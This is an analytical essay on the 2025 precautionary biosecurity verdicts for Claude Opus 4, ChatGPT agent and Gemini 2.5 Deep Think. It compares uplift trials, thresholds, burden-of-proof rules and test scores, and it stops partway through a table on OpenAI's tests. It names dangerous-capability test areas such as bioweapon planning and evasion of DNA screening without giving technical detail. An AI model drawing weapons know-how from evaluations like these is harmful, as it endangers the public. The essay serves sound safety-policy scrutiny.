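# The 2025 Precautionary Biology Verdicts on AI Models: New Evidence or Reinterpretation?

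## The three verdicts and the explanations offered for them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, pick up biology from their training text. Knowledge that helps a student fix a failed experiment could also help someone make a biological weapon. Since 2023, the leading developers have adopted written policies to test their most capable models for this danger and add protections if it grows. Until the spring of 2025, they repeatedly concluded that their models did not yet need the stronger protections.

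Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each departed from that pattern. Each released a model with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model could help a novice towards a biological weapon, though none had shown that its model could. Such a decision, made because a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability, is a precautionary verdict.

The companies may have reached these verdicts because tests found abilities that earlier models lacked, or because they began to interpret familiar results more strictly. In the second case, the verdicts are better evidence of a change in the companies' judgment than of biological danger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research on AI risks, substantial uncertainty remains about how such capabilities affect risk in practice.

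### The announcements

- **22 May 2025, Claude Opus 4.** Anthropic released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its package of stronger misuse and security protections, and wrote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the document that reports a model's tests and safeguards, that it could not "clearly rule out" the risks for which it had designed the package.
- **17 July 2025, ChatGPT agent.** In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) the company admitted to having no "definitive evidence" that the model, which browses the web and carries out long tasks, could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, but chose to treat it as if it could.
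- **1 August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.** Google reported in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) that this reasoning model had set off an early warning, and that it could not rule out that the model had reached the dangerous level itself.

Anthropic had released all its earlier models under the weaker ASL-2 protections and had determined that the most recent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not need stronger ones. OpenAI stated in its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* that even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe biological risks. Google likewise placed Gemini 2.5 Pro below the level it considered dangerous.

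Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, observed in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) that companies had moved within three months from denying dangerous capabilities to conceding that their best models might have them. He also included a fourth developer, xAI, which made a similar announcement about Grok 4 in August.

Two of the three companies had given advance notice, though. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it acknowledged that near-future models might warrant the stronger protections. On 18 June, a month before ChatGPT agent was released, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach its danger level. Fortune (2025) reported the next day that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected this of "some of the successors" of o3, then the company's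 leading reasoning model.

### What the companies were trying to measure

*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the internet and other ordinary resources alone. If one group scores 20 points out of 100 on a planning exercise and a similar group with a model scores 40, the uplift is twofold. The figure depends on what the comparison group may use, which differs between companies. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Anthropic uses the tools of 2023 as its baseline, and Google DeepMind uses a person without generative AI. All three baselines stay fixed as models improve, so a model that is barely better than its predecessor can still be far ahead of the baseline.

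A *novice* is someone with basic scientific training but no specialist experience in the task. Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, and OpenAI means anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Google uses the term "low-resourced actor", which describes a person's resources more than their education.

A *capability threshold* is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. For Anthropic, it is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI's counterpart, High capability, applies when a model gives novices "meaningful" help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and the relevant one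 involves a "substantial" increase in a person's ability to cause a mass casualty event. Google also sets a lower *alert threshold*, a test score indicating that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Deep Think had crossed the alert threshold, but it remained unclear whether it had reached the critical level.

The terms "significantly", "meaningful" and "substantial" set no numerical threshold. Companies attach numbers to individual tests, but someone still has to judge whether a set of scores amounts to significant help. OpenAI acknowledges this in its framework, which bases the decision on test results and "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

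A *rule-out* test result shows that a model is below a threshold, and a *rule-in* result shows that the model has reached it. On one set of virology tasks, for instance, Anthropic treats a score under 50% as ruling out the danger and a score above 80% as a sign of it, and tests further if the score is in between. Most of Anthropic's tests can only rule out the danger, because rule-in tests are harder to run and usually need trials with human participants.

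The research group Epoch AI reviewed eight developers' tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* and found that a low score on a biology question set is good evidence of low risk, while a high score is "highly ambiguous". A model that answers hard questions about laboratory work may still be of little use to a beginner in the lab. This asymmetry matters for the 2025 verdicts because, as its models improve, a company can lose its evidence of safety without gaining evidence of danger. What it does then depends on the *burden of proof*, meaning whether it must be shown that the model is dangerous or that it is not.

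### Four explanations

Four accounts of the verdicts are in circulation, often mixed together. They lead to different expectations about what the record should contain.

| Explanation | Scores | Written policies | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results new in kind | A jump, or success at tasks that earlier models failed | No change needed | The verdict follows the new result, whenever it comes |
| Steady gains across a fixed line | A smooth rise, with no break at the verdict | Threshold and standard of proof stay the same | Roughly predictable from the trend |
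| A changed burden of proof | Models with similar scores get opposite verdicts before and after the change | New wording, or old wording that the company applies more strictly | The verdict follows a revision of the policy or of practice |
| Outside motives | A loose link between scores and verdicts | Little change in the threshold itself | The verdict follows finished safeguards, rivals' announcements or political events |

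One explanation is that the results were new in kind, because the models of mid-2025 could do something their predecessors could not, such as carrying a long task through from start to finish. Anthropic reported that several outside partners found Claude Opus 4 "qualitatively" different from anything they had tested, and SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, noted some qualitatively new abilities in ChatGPT agent. Expert impressions like these need support from test scores. This explanation must also account for why three companies found something new within little more than ten weeks. The timing would be less surprising if all three had recently added the same features, such as longer reasoning and the use of software tools.

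**Steady gains across a fixed line.** On this account, model capabilities rose steadily and reached a fixed threshold in 2025. OpenAI explained its own verdict this way, writing that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High capability and that increases that each look minor can together carry a model over the threshold. Anthropic later gave a similar reason for Claude Opus 4, saying that improving performance on its tests meant it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific backgrounds. Both companies gave advance notice, which fits this account well because a steady trend is easier to forecast than a sudden jump. The account is weakest in assuming that the threshold was fixed, since a threshold defined in imprecise words can shift in meaning even if nobody edits the text.

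One explanation is that the burden of proof changed. Epoch AI found that existing tests do not provide strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, yet it concluded that it could "largely agree" with Anthropic's decision because the tests could not rule out the danger either. Those two judgements are consistent only if doubt counts in favour of caution. Under such a rule in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company will act as though a model has passed a threshold if it cannot show that the model is sufficiently far below it.

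Critics of the earlier, reassuring verdicts thought companies had called models safe when the evidence was uncertain. AI Lab Watch complained in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that companies published strong biology scores and usually did not explain why those scores indicated safety. If that is right, the 2025 verdicts were partly a correction, because the models just before them had been given the benefit of the doubt.

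Google updated its policy in February 2025, OpenAI in April, and Anthropic's current version took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4. This timing is only weak evidence that the burden of proof changed, because a revision shortly before a verdict shows such a change only if the relevant wording changed. A strict rule can also be in a policy for a long time without any effect, because models still fail the rule-out tests. When the rule first affects a verdict, an outsider can mistake the company's use of an old rule for a sudden change of attitude.

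**Outside motives.** Under these policies, a company that declares a model possibly dangerous may not release it until safeguards are in place. If the safeguards don't exist yet, a cautious verdict means delay and lost sales. Once they are running, it causes much less of either and may earn the company some credit with the public and legislators. Billy Perrigo pointed out in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, a TIME report published on the day of the launch, that the policy was voluntary, that Congress had passed no regulation of the most advanced models, and that breaking the policy would carry no external penalty beyond possible damage to the company's reputation.

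The incentives do not all favour caution. Epoch AI noted that developers could gain from testing or reporting too little, since a finding of danger brings friction. On that view, the usual incentive to reach a reassuring verdict must have weakened in 2025, and an obvious possible explanation is that safeguards were finished. OpenAI disclosed in June that it had already put early versions of its protections on o3 while still placing that model below High. But a careful company would also aim to have safeguards ready in time. OpenAI's framework commits the company to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision. A verdict that arrives together with its safeguards is therefore weak evidence of an ulterior motive. Stronger evidence would be two models with similar scores but different verdicts, where the main difference was whether safeguards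 were ready.

The four explanations are compatible. Steady gains may bring a model to the point where the rule-out tests no longer reassure anyone. The burden of proof then determines how that doubt is resolved, and safeguards that are already available make a cautious verdict easier to adopt. Even new abilities and steady gains, which seem to be competing explanations, can both appear in the same model on different tests. The useful question for each verdict is how much each factor contributed and whether the verdict would have been the same without it.

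### A numerical illustration

A verdict is either yes or no, but the factors behind it change by degrees, so it can flip without anything dramatic happening. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how.

Suppose that a company weighs the harm it expects from a model against the cost of protecting it. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives dangerous uplift, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the whole loss, precaution pays when

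*p* × *L* > *C*.

If the loss would be 1,000 and the safeguards cost 20, the break-even probability is 20 ÷ 1,000, or 2%. At a probability of 1%, the expected loss is 10, which is less than the safeguards cost, so the company leaves them off. If new evidence raises the probability to 3%, the expected loss is 30 and the verdict changes.

A verdict can change even when the evidence accumulates gradually. If the probability rises by 0.4 percentage points with each of six successive models, from 1.0% to 3.0%, the expected losses are 10, 14, 18, 22, 26 and 30. The verdict changes between the third and fourth models, although that step is no larger than the others. Someone who saw only the verdicts would wrongly infer a break in the series.

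Suppose the probability stays at 1% but the safeguards become cheaper, perhaps because engineers have finished building them for another product. At a cost of 5, the break-even probability drops to 0.5%. The expected loss is still 10, which now exceeds the cost, so the company adopts the safeguards although it has learned nothing new about the model. More effective safeguards also lower the break-even probability. At a cost of 20, it is 4% if the safeguards would prevent only half the loss, and it falls towards 2% as they improve.

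Changing the burden of proof can change the verdict, even without new evidence or cheaper safeguards. In the example with the original cost of 20 and the break-even point of 2%, the tests might be too crude to give a single probability, so that the company knows only that the probability is between 0.5% and 4%. If a rule requires safeguards only once someone has shown that the probability is above 2%, the company does nothing, because the probability might be as low as 0.5%. If the rule instead requires safeguards until someone has shown that the probability is below 2%, the company must act, because the probability might be as high as 4%.

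## Anthropic's verdict on Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic ran largely the same biological tests on Claude Opus 4 as on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had cleared in February 2025. It published both sets of results, so outsiders can compare the precautionary verdict with the earlier, reassuring one. Anthropic also tested Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that it released on the same day as Opus 4 and kept at ASL-2.

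The comparison has gaps. Anthropic treats some of its thresholds and results as sensitive, and shows its complete assessment only to outside testing partners.

### What changed between February and May

The February results come from Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, and the May results from the joint card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

| Test | 3.7 Sonnet, February | Sonnet 4, May | Opus 4, May | Change |
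|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial (uplift) | About 2.1×, later 1.53× | 1.70× | 2.53× | Moved |
| Expert red-teaming | Critical errors, no need for ASL-3 | Similar to 3.7 Sonnet | Substantially more risk in some areas | Moved |
| Long-form virology tasks | 69.7% (one task) | 55% and 63.5% | 83% and 72% | Moved, on a new scale |
| Weapons knowledge questions | 17 of 33 (18 in the May card) | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | Unmoved |
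| Evasion of DNA screening | Not in the February card | Failed | Failed | Unmoved |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Above expert average | Below 3.7 Sonnet, above experts | Slightly above 3.7 Sonnet | Saturated, according to Anthropic |
| LAB-Bench | Called saturated | Near human level | Human level or better on three of four parts | Saturated since February |

**Expert red-teaming.** Deloitte consultants with biosecurity experience questioned each model for three days, with and without its safeguards, to see how much it would help someone who wanted a biological weapon. In February they found 3.7 Sonnet sometimes more accurate than its predecessor, but it still made errors that would have stopped a real attempt. In May they reported substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in certain parts of developing a weapon, while Sonnet 4 performed much like 3.7 Sonnet. Both new models still made critical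 errors. The exercise has no score, so the change between February and May was in expert opinion. Deloitte also graded the planning trial, wrote the knowledge questions and helped to develop the virology tasks, so the results are less independent of one another than the number of tests suggests.

In the **long-form virology tasks**, a model uses software tools to work through a long chain of design and planning steps. The February evaluation had one task with 13 parts, and 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7% on it. The May evaluation had two tasks. Opus 4 scored 83% on the first, counting the best of five attempts, and 72% on the second.

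3.7 Sonnet's 70% in February and Opus 4's 83% in May are not on the same scale, so the modest difference between them does not measure the improvement. In May, Sonnet 4 scored 55% on the first task and 63.5% on the second, which Anthropic described as slightly better than 3.7 Sonnet. On the May scale, 3.7 Sonnet must therefore have scored below both figures, well under its February results. The task, the scoring or both had changed. Anthropic disclosed that it had re-scored the planning trial but gave no such notice for the virology tasks. On the May scale, Opus 4 beat 3.7 Sonnet by more than 28 points on the first task and more than 8 on the second.

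Anthropic used a rule-out line of 50% and a rule-in line of 80% for these tasks in both cards. Opus 4 scored 83% on one of the two tasks, which was above the rule-in line, but the company wrote only that the scores increased its level of concern. Sonnet 4 fell between the two lines on both tasks, as 3.7 Sonnet had in February. Anthropic later cleared both models, although neither had scored below the rule-out line. Most of the improvement came from the part of the tasks that tests design on a computer, rather than the part on laboratory protocols, which is closer to what a beginner would struggle with.

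**Knowledge questions.** Outside experts marked the models' answers to 33 questions about biological weapons and compared them with answers from people at several levels of training. Both new models beat the experts on 17 questions. The May card lists 18 for 3.7 Sonnet, while the February card listed 17. This small discrepancy fits Anthropic's warning that hand marking makes the test unreliable. The alarm line is 27 questions, which AI Lab Watch called "absurd". A model as good as the experts would beat them on about half the questions, or 16 to 17. The lack of improvement since February therefore suggests that Claude was already near expert level on these questions then, and that the alarm line requires it to be far better than the experts.

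**Evasion of DNA screening.** This test, new in the May card, measures whether a model can design DNA that would both work and get past the checks that DNA synthesis companies run on orders. Every model managed one or the other, but none managed both. The new models did worse than older ones on one of the six scoring criteria.

A saturated test is one on which models score so high that it no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. Anthropic changed its reading of the two saturated tests between the February and May cards, in opposite directions. For SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions on practical laboratory problems, the alarm threshold in February was expert-level performance in every subfield of virology. In May it was the average score of expert virologists, 22.1%. Because 3.7 Sonnet had already passed this lower threshold, Anthropic declared the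 test saturated. Epoch AI thought this was probably a mistake, since the best model score at the time was 43.8%, which left plenty of room for improvement.

In February, Anthropic said that LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice test of research skills from the non-profit FutureHouse, was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. In May, the company again compared its models with the original threshold, human-level performance on all four parts of the test, and reported that Opus 4 fell short on one part, reading scientific figures. AI Lab Watch noticed that Anthropic had dropped the earlier warning.

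Opus 4's gains came on tests that involve long tasks or extended conversations, while its results on the question sets barely changed. Anthropic likewise reported better use of tools and better work on long tasks, with "mixed performance on dangerous bioweapons-related knowledge". This is some evidence that Opus 4 could do something its predecessors could not. But the question sets were unlikely to show any gain, because Anthropic considered two of them saturated and the third too noisy.

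### The planning trial

The planning trial is the only test whose result Anthropic tied directly to the verdict. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic had reported a trial of this kind.

Anthropic hired groups of 8 to 10 people through the contractors Sepal AI and Mercor and gave them up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only the internet. The other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed, and had access to its research tool and its extended thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

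The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11% and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%. Every participant made at least one critical failure, an error that would have prevented the plan from working. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), which Anthropic published in September, added that the groups with Claude made substantially fewer such failures than the control group.

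Relative to the control group, the uplift was 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. (The rounded averages give very slightly lower ratios.) An uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, according to the company, and an uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk. With a control score of 25%, these lines correspond to the following average scores:

- 2.8 × 25% = 70%
- 5 × 25% = 125%

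The group using Opus 4 scored 7 percentage points below the upper limit of acceptable risk. If the maximum score is 100%, the highest possible uplift over a 25% baseline is 4x, so no group could reach the danger line. Epoch AI pointed out that Anthropic had not specified the range of possible scores.

Anthropic also gave an alternative danger line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. If it means the difference between the two averages, the group with the model would have to score 105%. Epoch AI suggested dividing that difference by the score of the group with the model. An uplift of 5 then gives (5 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0.8, so the two danger lines agree, but no group could score high enough to reach either. A third possibility is that "0.8" is a garbled version of a line Anthropic pre-registered in February, which treated an average score of 80% in the group with the model as a sign of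 ASL-3 capability. In that case, Opus 4's group was 17 points short of an achievable target.

According to the February card, Anthropic worked out the ratios of 2.8 and 5 for a "real-world" trial and applied them to a written exercise to be cautious. A fivefold increase makes sense for someone whose chance of success starts at 1%, but makes little sense for a test on which people without the model already score 25%. The ratio in this trial could therefore help rule out danger but could hardly confirm it.

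### Why 2.53 was too close to 2.8

An uplift of 2.53 is below the limit Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company judged it "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". Part of the reason may be that groups of 8 to 10 people give imprecise averages.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how imprecise. Suppose each group had nine members and the figures after the ± sign are standard deviations, which Anthropic did not specify. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group's size, so for both the Opus 4 group and the control group it is 13 ÷ 3, or about 4.3 points. The relative error of the uplift is then roughly

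√((4.3 ÷ 63)² + (4.3 ÷ 25)²) ≈ 0.19,

or 19%. Two standard errors either side of 2.53 give a range from about 1.6 to 3.5, and 2.8 is well inside it. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives a range from about 1.0 to 2.4, which excludes 2.8. On these assumptions the trial could clear Sonnet 4 and could not clear Opus 4, and those were the verdicts that Anthropic reached.

The size of the jump from 3.7 Sonnet is harder to establish. In Anthropic's February trial, outside participants from Sepal scored 24% without a model and 50% with a version of 3.7 Sonnet, while Anthropic employees scored 27% and 57%. Anthropic put the uplift at about 2.1x, but it fell to 1.53x under a rubric that Deloitte later updated.

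In the figures Anthropic first published, uplift rose from 2.1 to 2.53, an increase of about 20%. Under the updated rubric, it rose from 1.53 to 2.53, an increase of 65%. Sonnet 4's uplift of 1.70 looks like a decline from 2.1 but a small increase from 1.53. The updated rubric is the better basis for comparison because it applies one standard to all three models. But Anthropic did not publish its reasons for the update or the two averages behind the 1.53, so outsiders cannot tell whether the plans written with Claude scored lower under the new rubric or the control group's plans scored higher.

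The change of rubric probably did not cause Anthropic's failure to clear Opus 4, and if anything it made a precautionary verdict less likely. The new rubric lowered the uplift of 3.7 Sonnet while the 2.8 line stayed where it was, which left later models more room beneath it. If the old rubric had raised Opus 4's uplift in the same proportion as 3.7 Sonnet's, the result would have been about 3.5, clearly above the line. Sonnet 4's would have been about 2.3, still below the line but higher than 3.7 Sonnet's original figure. The change did, however, contribute a good deal to the impression that Opus 4 was far ahead of all earlier models.

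### Opus 4 beside Sonnet 4

The best argument that the verdict rested on new evidence is that Anthropic did not extend it to Sonnet 4. The company assessed both models in the same month, under the same policy and rubric. If it had merely become more nervous, or wanted to make a show of caution, it could have put both under ASL-3. Anthropic said that Opus 4 had "substantially greater capabilities in CBRN-related evaluations", and the outside testers supported this by finding Opus 4 "qualitatively" different. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo that Opus 4 had done significantly better in the uplift trials than both Google search and earlier models.

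Other results in the same card make Opus 4 look less exceptional. Anthropic also tested for a higher threshold, ASL-4, which concerns help for state weapons programmes. A bioengineering expert who spent two days with versions of Opus 4 without safeguards found it about as capable overall as a similar version of 3.7 Sonnet. On SecureBio's questions about creative biological engineering, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, 3.7 Sonnet 0.41 and Sonnet 4 0.37, with margins of 0.08 to 0.10. All three models were clearly below the rule-out line on four of six computational biology tasks. These tests concern helping experts to make something new, so they do not contradict a trial about helping novices to plan, but they suggest that the improvement was confined to certain kinds of work.

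Anthropic uses the name Sonnet for its mid-sized models and Opus for its largest, and it had not released an Opus model since Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. Uplift rose only from 1.53 to 1.70 between one Sonnet and the next. Much of the jump to Opus 4 may reflect the return to a larger model after steady improvement in smaller ones, which would look abrupt from one release to the next even if the underlying progress was smooth.

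Anthropic's case for clearing Sonnet 4 was also weaker than it sounded. AI Lab Watch objected that the company repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which does not show that Sonnet 4 was safe. Sonnet 4's virology results fell in the range where Anthropic's own rule calls for further evaluation. The results of its planning trial were preliminary and came from an earlier version of the model that was probably less capable than the released one. Even so, Anthropic's report on the new safeguards, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), states that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern". That is a stronger claim than the system card's statement that Sonnet 4 "remained below" the thresholds, and the virology scores do not support it.

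### The decision before the tests

The safeguards report also contains the main evidence that the verdict was not a response to Opus 4's results. Anthropic wrote that after the launch of 3.7 Sonnet, it had decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections "even if we had not yet determined that they were necessary". It said it wanted to be able to apply the protections before they might be required, and expected to need practice in running and refining them.

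By this account, Opus 4 would have launched under ASL-3 even if it had scored no higher than Sonnet 4. The test results determined what Anthropic could truthfully say about the model's need for those protections. Had the scores been low, the company could have announced that it was trying out ASL-3 on a model that did not need it. Instead it announced that it could not rule out the need. The safeguards report gives both the advance decision and Opus 4's "clearly superior performance" as explanations. They are compatible because the decision explains why the model got the protections, and the performance explains why Anthropic could not rule out that it needed them.

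The advance decision also weakens the argument from Sonnet 4, because it covered only the company's next top model, Opus 4. Anthropic would have applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 and not to Sonnet 4 even if their scores had been identical, so the difference in protection does not independently confirm a difference in danger. That confirmation has to come from the scores, especially those from the planning trial.

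However, Anthropic made the advance decision in response to earlier tests. In the February card, it wrote that, given its recent results, there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would require ASL-3. It had seen scores rising and expected them to keep rising. Their continued rise was real evidence, although preparing for it in advance made Anthropic's eventual verdict less informative to outsiders.

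### The burden of proof in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic may also have changed the standard by which it judged the results. The text of its policy gives little support to this idea. The version that Anthropic adopted in October 2024, four months before the release of 3.7 Sonnet, already contained the rule that a model counts as past the threshold unless the company can show that it is "sufficiently far below" it. Making that case took four steps:

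1. Identify the most likely and most serious ways in which someone could misuse the model, and show that no substantial one is missing.
2. Run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills.
3. Show that researchers with realistic resources cannot draw sufficiently useful help out of a version without safeguards.
4. Forecast informally whether further training and better techniques will raise the results before the next round of tests.

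A footnote anticipated something close to the situation of May 2025. It said there might be a substantial period in which models were "not demonstrably close" to the threshold, but Anthropic chose to apply the safeguards anyway because it could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction. The version in force when Opus 4 launched, which Anthropic had amended that month, still required capabilities to be "sufficiently far away" from the threshold.

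In *Claude 4 You*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz approved of how Anthropic handled the uncertainty, writing that "What matters is what we can rule out, not what we can rule in." He saw the launch as a test of whether a company would follow the spirit of its safety policy or look for a technical reason to avoid acting on it.

The requirement that a model be "sufficiently far" from the threshold also helps explain why an uplift below 2.8 was not enough. Under the policy, Anthropic had to judge whether a model was unlikely to reach the threshold even after others had improved it with widely available techniques, so it needed a margin for gains after release. In February the groups with 3.7 Sonnet scored 17 and 19 points less than an uplift of 2.8 would have required. In May the group with Opus 4 was 7 points short. The policy gives no number for "sufficiently far", but anyone who accepted the February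 margin as adequate could reasonably have rejected the one in May.

If Anthropic had changed the burden of proof between February and May, it should have treated similar scores differently in those months. It cleared 3.7 Sonnet in February and Sonnet 4 in May. Both models had middling scores on the virology tasks, beat the expert average on the VCT, answered about 17 of the 33 knowledge questions better than experts and gave a planning uplift well below 2.8. Two models are a small sample, and the company had some commercial reason to keep its mid-sized model free of extra restrictions. Still, the two decisions show no sign that the standard became stricter over those three months.

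One can argue instead that the standard had been too loose in February. By then LAB-Bench no longer counted, 3.7 Sonnet had outscored the experts on the VCT, and the virology result was inconclusive. The first results were confusing enough that Anthropic's testing team and the internal team that reviews its work argued through several extra rounds before settling on ASL-2. The case for clearing the model rested mainly on the planning trial, the judgment of Deloitte's experts and the critical errors the model still made. Anthropic relied on the same three kinds of evidence for Sonnet 4.

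Anthropic was less consistent about what its policy required for Opus 4. In the launch announcement, it said that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution", as if ASL-3 were optional. But it acknowledged in the same announcement that the policy requires the stronger standard in cases of doubt. Anthropic therefore had to apply the protections, whatever it had decided after the February launch.

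### How much the tests could show

Epoch AI published its review of developers' biological tests three weeks after the launch. Anthropic had reported more tests than its competitors and in greater detail, with ten for Opus 4 against four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. But Epoch AI found that outsiders still had to take the results largely on trust. Anthropic had not published the planning trial's rubric or explained how it chose its thresholds of 2.8 and 5. Withholding the rubric is sensible, since it could help someone write a good plan, but Anthropic could have published the range of possible scores without revealing anything dangerous.

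People who doubt that chatbots make biological weapons more likely raise two objections. The first is that the work requires *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that is hard to write down and is usually learned by doing, so someone could write an excellent plan with Claude's help and still fail in the laboratory. The second is that laboratories for this kind of work are expensive and difficult to assemble without attracting notice. The tests hardly address these objections, because a written planning trial does not measure tacit knowledge and covers equipment at most as an item in the plan.

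Epoch AI did not think these objections settled the matter. It argued that expert virologists do not seem to regard manual skill as much more important than other obstacles, that some tacit knowledge can be put into words, and that many people already have access to laboratories. Anthropic was undecided on the same point. It wrote that some of the experts it surveyed thought the tacit knowledge barrier was overstated, and that its estimates of real-world uplift relied on a probabilistic model, which it did not publish.

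Because the danger was still plausible, Epoch AI found Anthropic "largely justified" in activating ASL-3 despite the weak evidence. This reasoning is sound for a single decision but creates a problem for later ones, because once a developer's tests can no longer rule out danger, they won't rule it out for any more capable model either, whether or not that model could help anyone in a laboratory. Only harder tests can solve this, and Epoch AI looked to trials in which novices do real laboratory work. Anthropic had run a very small trial of this kind in 2024, which found no uplift, and was helping to fund a larger one.

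Epoch AI warned that such trials can mislead in both directions. They may exaggerate uplift if the task is too easy or if the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would have to find, and they may understate it if participants have less time and determination than a real attacker. Anthropic kept its verdict on Opus 4 provisional. It continued to evaluate the model and said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if the stronger protections proved unnecessary.

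## OpenAI's verdict on ChatGPT agent, July 2025

For about five months before its own precautionary verdict, OpenAI described its models as close to the High threshold but treated none of them as having reached it. The models it judged in those months were closely related. Deep research, a tool that searches the web in many steps and writes reports, ran on an early version of o3. OpenAI released o3 itself in April 2025 and ChatGPT agent, from the same family, in July. The agent scored similarly to o3 on most of OpenAI's own biology tests, but OpenAI placed o3 below High and treated the agent as High.

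### From "on the cusp" to High

In its February 2025 *deep research* system card, OpenAI wrote that several biology tests indicated that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. It rated deep research Medium, the level below High, because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. OpenAI expected capabilities to keep rising rapidly and models to cross the High threshold "in the near future".

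OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, released two months later in April, repeats the passage almost word for word and places both models below the High threshold.

In its firmer June forecast, OpenAI expected that upcoming models "will reach" High. It admitted that its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, but it refused to wait for an attack before deciding how much protection was enough. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, the company's executives gave no exact date for the first such model. Heidecke said they worried mainly about people replicating threats that experts already know well, because models could not yet help create completely new ones.

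OpenAI released ChatGPT agent 29 days after the forecast. It runs biology tests while it is still training a model, so it had probably seen early results for the agent when it made the forecast, which makes the forecast less impressive as a prediction. The verdict was also weaker than the June forecast that models would reach High, because OpenAI could not show that the agent had done so.

OpenAI attributed its decision to the model's "increased capabilities" in its launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025). Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid...*, quoted Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who called the risk "very real". Barak allowed that in 2024 models might have offered only what a search engine could find, but thought this was "definitely not true today". He also conceded that "we can't say for sure" whether the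 agent could enable a novice to cause severe harm. The change Barak described happened sometime between 2024 and July 2025, a period that includes the releases of deep research and o3, so it is better evidence of a gradual rise than of a jump with ChatGPT agent.

### The argument from small steps

In the agent's system card, OpenAI based the verdict on an "incremental improvement" over models that were already close to the threshold, and argued that such small improvements add up.

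OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline prevents small increases in danger from adding up unnoticed. A developer that only compares each new model with the last can conclude every time that the new one isn't much more dangerous, and still end up far past the threshold.

But the argument does not show which model crosses the threshold. If capabilities keep rising and the threshold stays fixed, some model must eventually cross it, and the first could have been deep research, o3, the agent or a later model. OpenAI could have used the same words about o3 in April, because o3 was a later version of the model behind deep research, which the company already considered to be on the cusp.

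To justify singling out the agent, OpenAI would have had to show how far each model had advanced since 2021 and where the capability threshold lay. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are scores chosen in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a capability threshold. It did not state any for biology in the agent's card, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agent reached a threshold that o3 had not.

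On a more charitable reading, nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies, so each improvement makes it a little more likely that the latest model has crossed it, until the probability is too high to ignore. The verdict would then depend on how much risk OpenAI was willing to accept, and the company did not disclose whether it had become less willing between April and July.

In cybersecurity, as in biology, OpenAI found that the agent performed about as well as o3, but it left the agent below High in cybersecurity. This fits the argument from small steps, because OpenAI had described its models as on the cusp of High only in biology. It also suggests that the size of the latest gain mattered less to the verdict than how close OpenAI already believed its models were to High.

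### The tests against o3

OpenAI repeated the four biology tests it had used for o3 in April. Its testing included "helpful-only" versions of the models, which it trains to answer even dangerous requests, so that refusals would not hide what a model could do.

| Test | Human comparison | ChatGPT agent | Comparison with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on creating a biological threat | None given | Above 20% at each of five stages | o3 also above 20% |
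| Virology troubleshooting with images, 350 questions | Average 40% | Above the average | No higher |
| Open-ended protocol questions, 108 questions | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% | Below both | Higher |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 80th-percentile expert 63%, expert consensus 80% | Between the two | o3 in the same range |

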